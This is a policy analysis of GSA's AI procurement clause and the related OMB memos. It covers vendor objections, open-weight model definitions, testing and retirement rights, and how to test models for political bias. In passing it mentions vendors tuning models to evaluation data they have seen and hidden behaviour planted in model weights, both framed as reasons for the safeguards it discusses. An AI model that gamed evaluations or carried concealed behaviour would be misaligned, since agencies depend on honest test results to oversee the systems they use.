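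*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA narrowed the licence in June to the scope of the contract. An agency that wants a use the vendor forbids would do best to secure it in the order, because the clause overrides a vendor's policy only where the two conflict. Will's account of the October text doesn't mention a bar on refusals, but it says the government may suspend use of a model at any time. The government seems to have a strong right to stop using a model but a much weaker claim on what the model must do.

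### The vendors' case

Palantir, which sells software platforms on which customers can run other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the clause. In its August filing, the company argued that GSA has no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule, and that the clause is incompatible with commercial practice and contrary to the administration's priorities. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes the filing at length.

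The argument about authority looks formally weak, because the deviation binds GSA's contracting staff and GSA's contracts, and other agencies can still buy elsewhere. It has more substance in practice, because Alston & Bird notes that GSA intends the clause for its government-wide contract vehicles, and the White House is steering agencies towards those vehicles. On priorities, OMB has told agencies to minimise regulations that lack a basis in statute or executive order or are not essential to sound procurement. GSA can answer that M-25-22 requires terms such as the training ban, but that answer does not cover provisions that go beyond the memo.

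Palantir also objected to holding platform providers responsible for models they do not control, calling this "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption." A provider can restrict who sees the data and log what the model does, but it cannot retrain someone else's model or inspect how the developer built it.

Nvidia, the chipmaker, criticized the same rules from the opposite side. Its representative Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Under the June draft, flowdown depended on a company's role, and Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that it would reach developers with no part in the prime contract. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may never learn that an agency is using it.

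GSA adopted that principle in October, and it helps Nvidia more than Palantir. When a platform runs a downloaded model for an agency, only the platform sees the Government Data, not the model's publisher, so duties tied to handling that data fall on the platform. This makes sense for rules on storage, access and deletion, but not for rules on how a model behaves, where Palantir's objection still applies.

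Other industry groups proposed different divisions of responsibility. BSA, a software trade association, wanted the clause to cover LLM developers, and to cover service providers only if they build and run custom systems for the government. ACT asked GSA to exclude developers of open models who do not host them (*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology*, 2026). If GSA had accepted every such request, the clause could have left no company responsible for a downloaded model that an agency used on a commercial platform.

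The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents contractors of all sizes, and its members account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts. Its spring filing, *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), questioned the draft's scope, the contractor's responsibility for service providers and the terms on intellectual property. Its summer filing, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), returned to the problem of contractors' limited control. It said members generally cannot guarantee that a model is neutral, stop a commercial provider's staff from reviewing content, or make the provider disclose a model's intermediate steps.

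GSA only partly addressed this objection. The prime contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, but it must now use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors. Lawyers may disagree about whether this is an improvement. Will presents "best efforts" as more demanding than the "due diligence" in the June draft, whereas Wiley describes a duty to use best efforts to conduct due diligence, which sounds more lenient toward a contractor that tries and fails.

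### American AI and open models

The March draft banned foreign AI systems. It used OMB's definition of American AI, which doesn't address products with parts from several countries. That was a serious problem for vendors, because modern software uses open-source components from around the world. In June GSA replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize the use of" American AI. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the shift towards screening foreign ownership by risk (PSC 2026). BSA still wanted GSA to drop the foreign restrictions on open-source components.

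Open-weight models became the subject of a larger dispute. In July more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Palantir, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter urging the government to protect open-weight models. The companies argued that these models make advanced AI more widely available and save users from depending on one provider. They also said that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The argument most relevant to GSA's clause is that anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers. An agency that does so does not send its prompts to an outside company, which protects them better than a contractual promise would.

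In October GSA responded with three definitions:

| Term | What the public can get | Exempt from flowdown of foreign-control rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | Architecture, parameters, code and datasets | Yes |
| Open-LLM component | Source code, under a licence to use, study, modify and redistribute it | Yes |
| Open-weight model | Parameters, but not the training code and data | No |

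The exemption covers fully open models but not the open-weight models the signatories had campaigned for. Security is a plausible reason for the distinction, because outsiders with the training data and code can look for signs that someone has planted hidden behaviour in a model, which is much harder with the parameters alone. But few developers are likely to publish all their training data, partly because of copyright, so the exemption may seldom matter.

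The rule is also hard to reconcile with the new definition of a subcontractor, which excludes a publisher that never handles Government Data. The reseller therefore seems to have nobody to pass the foreign-control rules to, and will probably have to establish for itself who controls the model's developer. GSA could resolve this in the formal rulemaking, but it has not set a date for that.

PSC had also asked for a phased introduction, but GSA left three weeks between issuing the clause and making it mandatory. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw "many improvements" in October but said several provisions could still keep companies out of the public sector. Some vendors had warned during the summer that they might sell to the government outside GSA. If many did, agencies would again have to negotiate AI terms one contract at a time.

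## Testing AI systems before and after purchase

In both memos, OMB expects agencies to test AI before choosing a vendor and to keep checking it during the contract. Under M-25-22, agencies must test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" when they evaluate offers, and should consider building a test environment on their own networks. During market research, they should also seek demonstrations in realistic conditions, because a model that does well in a vendor's demonstration may fail on an agency's scanned forms.

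OMB is more exact about the period after award. The contract must let the agency check the system's performance and risks regularly, for instance every quarter. In an independent evaluation, the agency must use data that it has defined itself and that resembles what the system will handle in practice. The vendor should not have access to this data. For example, an agency that wants a model to summarise disability claims might set aside 300 old claims, have its own examiners list the facts that a good summary must include, and count how many the model leaves out. A vendor that had seen those claims could tune the model to them, and the score would then be a poor guide to how the model handles new claims.

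An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead. The agency must watch the testing closely and, if practicable, obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. The contract must describe the vendor's test procedures and may not bar the agency from sharing the methods and results internally. OMB does not require anyone to publish the methods or results.

Several other measures are optional. OMB encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and restore the old version if the new one falls short. Where practicable, agencies should also decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, and periodically review whether it is worth its cost. VA made such a judgement when it dropped its tool for spotting suicidal thinking.

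For high-impact AI, OMB says the contract must ensure compliance with the minimum risk practices in M-25-21, the companion memo on how agencies use AI. The agency should also require enough information from the vendor to complete an AI impact assessment. An agency that wrongly expects a purchase to be low-impact may therefore ask for too little at the start and have to negotiate for the rest later.

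M-25-22 is looser than M-24-18 mainly in what vendors must disclose, because OMB dropped the provisions on red-teaming results and serious malfunctions. An agency can hardly get this information on its own. A test on 300 claims measures ordinary accuracy but is unlikely to reveal a rare failure that the vendor has already seen at another customer.

### GSA's own testing

Designing good tests requires specialists, and GSA has offered to do part of the work centrally. The side-by-side comparisons on USAi help agencies find out which model their staff prefer, but staff may not notice mistakes in fluent answers or a fault that appears once in a thousand requests.

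To improve on this, GSA has made an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within the federal standards agency NIST. CAISI will supply tools and advice on methods, which GSA will use to evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. GSA and NIST will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Their announcement doesn't specify any benchmarks, pass marks or publication dates, so it is better read as a plan than as evidence of how well GSA tests AI systems.

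Central testing can do only part of what OMB asks for. A general score for summarising documents cannot replace the test on disability claims, but an agency could use it to avoid testing eight models when only two are plausible. GSA has a stake in the results because it negotiates the price agreements, runs the platform and describes the partnership's goal as helping agencies adopt AI faster. If GSA published its methods, outsiders could check whether that stake had affected the scores.

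### Testing rights in the October clause

Under the October clause, the government can run its own automated benchmarks on the system its employees use. This matters because a vendor can add filters, standing instructions and document search to a model, and any of them can change the answers. According to Zava's analysis of the clause, the contractor must make "best efforts" to provide the tools and interfaces for these tests. GSA's March draft had required the contractor to provide them outright.

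GSA said in March that the government had no obligation to disclose its benchmarks or methods. Secrecy keeps vendors from training their models on the test questions, but a vendor that fails may have little idea what to fix. The law firm PilieroMazza reports that the June draft required the government to disclose enough for the contractor to correct the problem.

For AI agents and other systems that work in several steps, the contractor must supply a summary of recorded actions, including which model handled a request and what sources it retrieved. The summary has to cover only what the system performs and records. GSA warns that it is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so an agency could use it to find out that an AI agent opened the wrong file but might not learn why.

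The contractor must also report harmful changes within seven calendar days of identifying them. According to Will, these are changes that materially increase bias, weaken guardrails or make the model less capable or truthful. If a vendor alters a model on 2 November, notices the damage on 20 November and reports it on 27 November, it has met the deadline, but the agency has used the worse model for 25 days. An agency that reruns its 300 claims every week would probably find out sooner.

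GSA kept the March draft's 30- and 15-day overlaps between old and new model versions, along with the "reasonable efforts" qualifier. The rule is weaker if another company controls the retirement date. The contractor must then pass on that company's notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.

Zava describes a real model retirement to which these rules can be applied. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Suppose an agency's claims software uses the old model under an order that already contains the clause, and Sonnet 5.5 counts as a major new version.

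| Date | If Anthropic is the contractor | If a reseller is the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Anthropic announces the retirement | The reseller receives Anthropic's notice |
| 7 October | No deadline | Last day for the reseller to tell the agency |
| 31 October | Last day to open Sonnet 5.5 for a full 30-day overlap | No fixed date for access to Sonnet 5.5 |
| 30 November | Sonnet 4.5 retires | Sonnet 4.5 retires |

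The reseller's customer would have at least 54 days' warning here, plenty of time to rerun the claims if it can get early access to Sonnet 5.5. But the developer decides how much notice to give. If Anthropic had given only two weeks' notice, the reseller could have waited a week to pass it on, leaving the agency seven days, without breaching the clause. An agency can also lose its testing tools. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and interface to shut down the same day Sonnet 4.5 retired.

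If a model fails a test, the government can suspend its use. In the March and June drafts, suspension lasted until the vendor had satisfactorily addressed "performance issues", which implied that the government needed such issues to suspend a model. The October wording allows suspension "at any time", without that condition. An agency can therefore stop using a faulty claims model the same day. A vendor that charges by the token also stops earning income from that model, whether or not the government had a good reason.

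### The unbiased AI principles

The sharpest dispute over testing concerns political bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

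In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to carry out the order. Since 11 December 2025, every new solicitation or order for an LLM has had to include contract terms on the principles. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

OMB relies mostly on documents. Agencies must ask each vendor for:

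- its acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about the instructions the vendor gives the model, its content filters, any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, when possible. OMB sets no benchmark or pass mark for neutrality, but agencies should make the relevant terms material to payment so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

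GSA included both principles in its March draft, published five days before OMB's deadline for agencies to update their procurement policies. The draft named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma and left out the exception for judgements that users request or can see. It also made vendors liable for decommissioning costs if an agency terminated a contract because the vendor had violated the principles. The June draft still required contractors to develop and monitor models in line with the principles, as Crowell & Moring noted.

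In October GSA removed most of this language. The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective on factual questions, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The government can still request documents and test methods connected with the principles. It also kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase from the March draft, although the clause no longer expressly tells contractors to avoid such content. An agency may still add a neutrality term to an order, because OMB's memo remains in force.

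### The case for testing neutrality, and the replies

The administration wants models that produce "reliable outputs free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas", in Vought's words. Federal employees use these models to summarise evidence and draft documents, so a slant in one popular model could affect thousands of pieces of work without anyone choosing it. Civil servants are supposed to serve governments of either party, and it is reasonable to expect the same of their software. The order leaves companies free to sell other models to other customers. Buyers have more reason to trust a vendor's assurance of neutrality if they can check it.

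Critics mostly accept that the government should evaluate models for bias. In reactions collected in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported such evaluations and called bias a significant problem. But she objected to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which she said "could mean very different things to different people". An agency might use the phrase to reject a vendor because officials disliked its model's output on some subject.

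Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly worried that an official could interpret the new accuracy duty broadly to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor". He still thought the October text struck a better balance, with less opportunity for political misuse. His concern seems more serious given the suspension right, which lets an agency suspend a model without first showing that the vendor broke the contract.

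Jessica Tillipman welcomed the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She acknowledged that the executive order limits what GSA can do, but said the changes show "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

The contractual difficulty is that contractors have limited control over other companies' models, a concern the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had raised over the summer. OMB partly concedes this in its memo, writing that what a reseller can disclose or change depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. "Reasonable efforts" is a more realistic standard for a reseller, though it may leave the agency little recourse if the developer refuses to help.

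ACT objected that the principles could cover ordinary choices about training data. Every developer decides which sources to include and which to filter out, and a critic can call almost any of these choices ideological. The order's ban on *intentional* encoding gives developers some protection, but testing a model's answers cannot show what its developer intended.

### Can such a test be reliable?

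Testers can fairly easily check whether content is unsolicited by asking plain factual questions, such as what a benefits rule says, and counting the answers that add a political opinion. Deciding what is ideological is harder, because someone has to judge whether a statement about climate change or racial gaps in mortgage lending is a factual finding or a political position.

OMB mentions one method, the use of prompt pairs. A tester asks a model to argue for stricter gun laws and then for looser ones, and a grader decides which request got the better answer. Suppose a hypothetical test has 400 such pairs, and the left-leaning request wins in 60% of them. An even-handed model would average 50%, with a standard error of

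√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 2.5 percentage points.

Chance alone would usually keep the result between 45% and 55%, so 60% looks like a real slant.

That calculation treats the 400 pairs as independent. If the tester wrote 20 pairs on each of 20 topics, and the model favours the same side in every pair on a topic, the test effectively has only 20 observations. The standard error rises to about 11 points, and a result of 60% could easily be due to chance. The tester can fix this by covering more topics.

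Testing a model on more topics will not settle what score it ought to get. Equal treatment of both sides is a sensible goal for gun laws, but a model that argued equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would fail the duty of accuracy, so the two principles can conflict. Someone has to decide which topics are open questions and which are settled, and officials of different parties would disagree about some of them. The grader, whether a person or another model, may also be biased.

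A fixed set of prompt pairs can still be useful for comparing two models, or for checking whether an update has shifted a model's answers, because the same topics and grader apply to both measurements. It is a much weaker basis for declaring a single model ideological and suspending it. Before suspending a model on the basis of such a test, GSA should publish how it chooses topics, how it grades answers and what score it would accept. It could still keep the prompts secret, as OMB already advises for other evaluation data.
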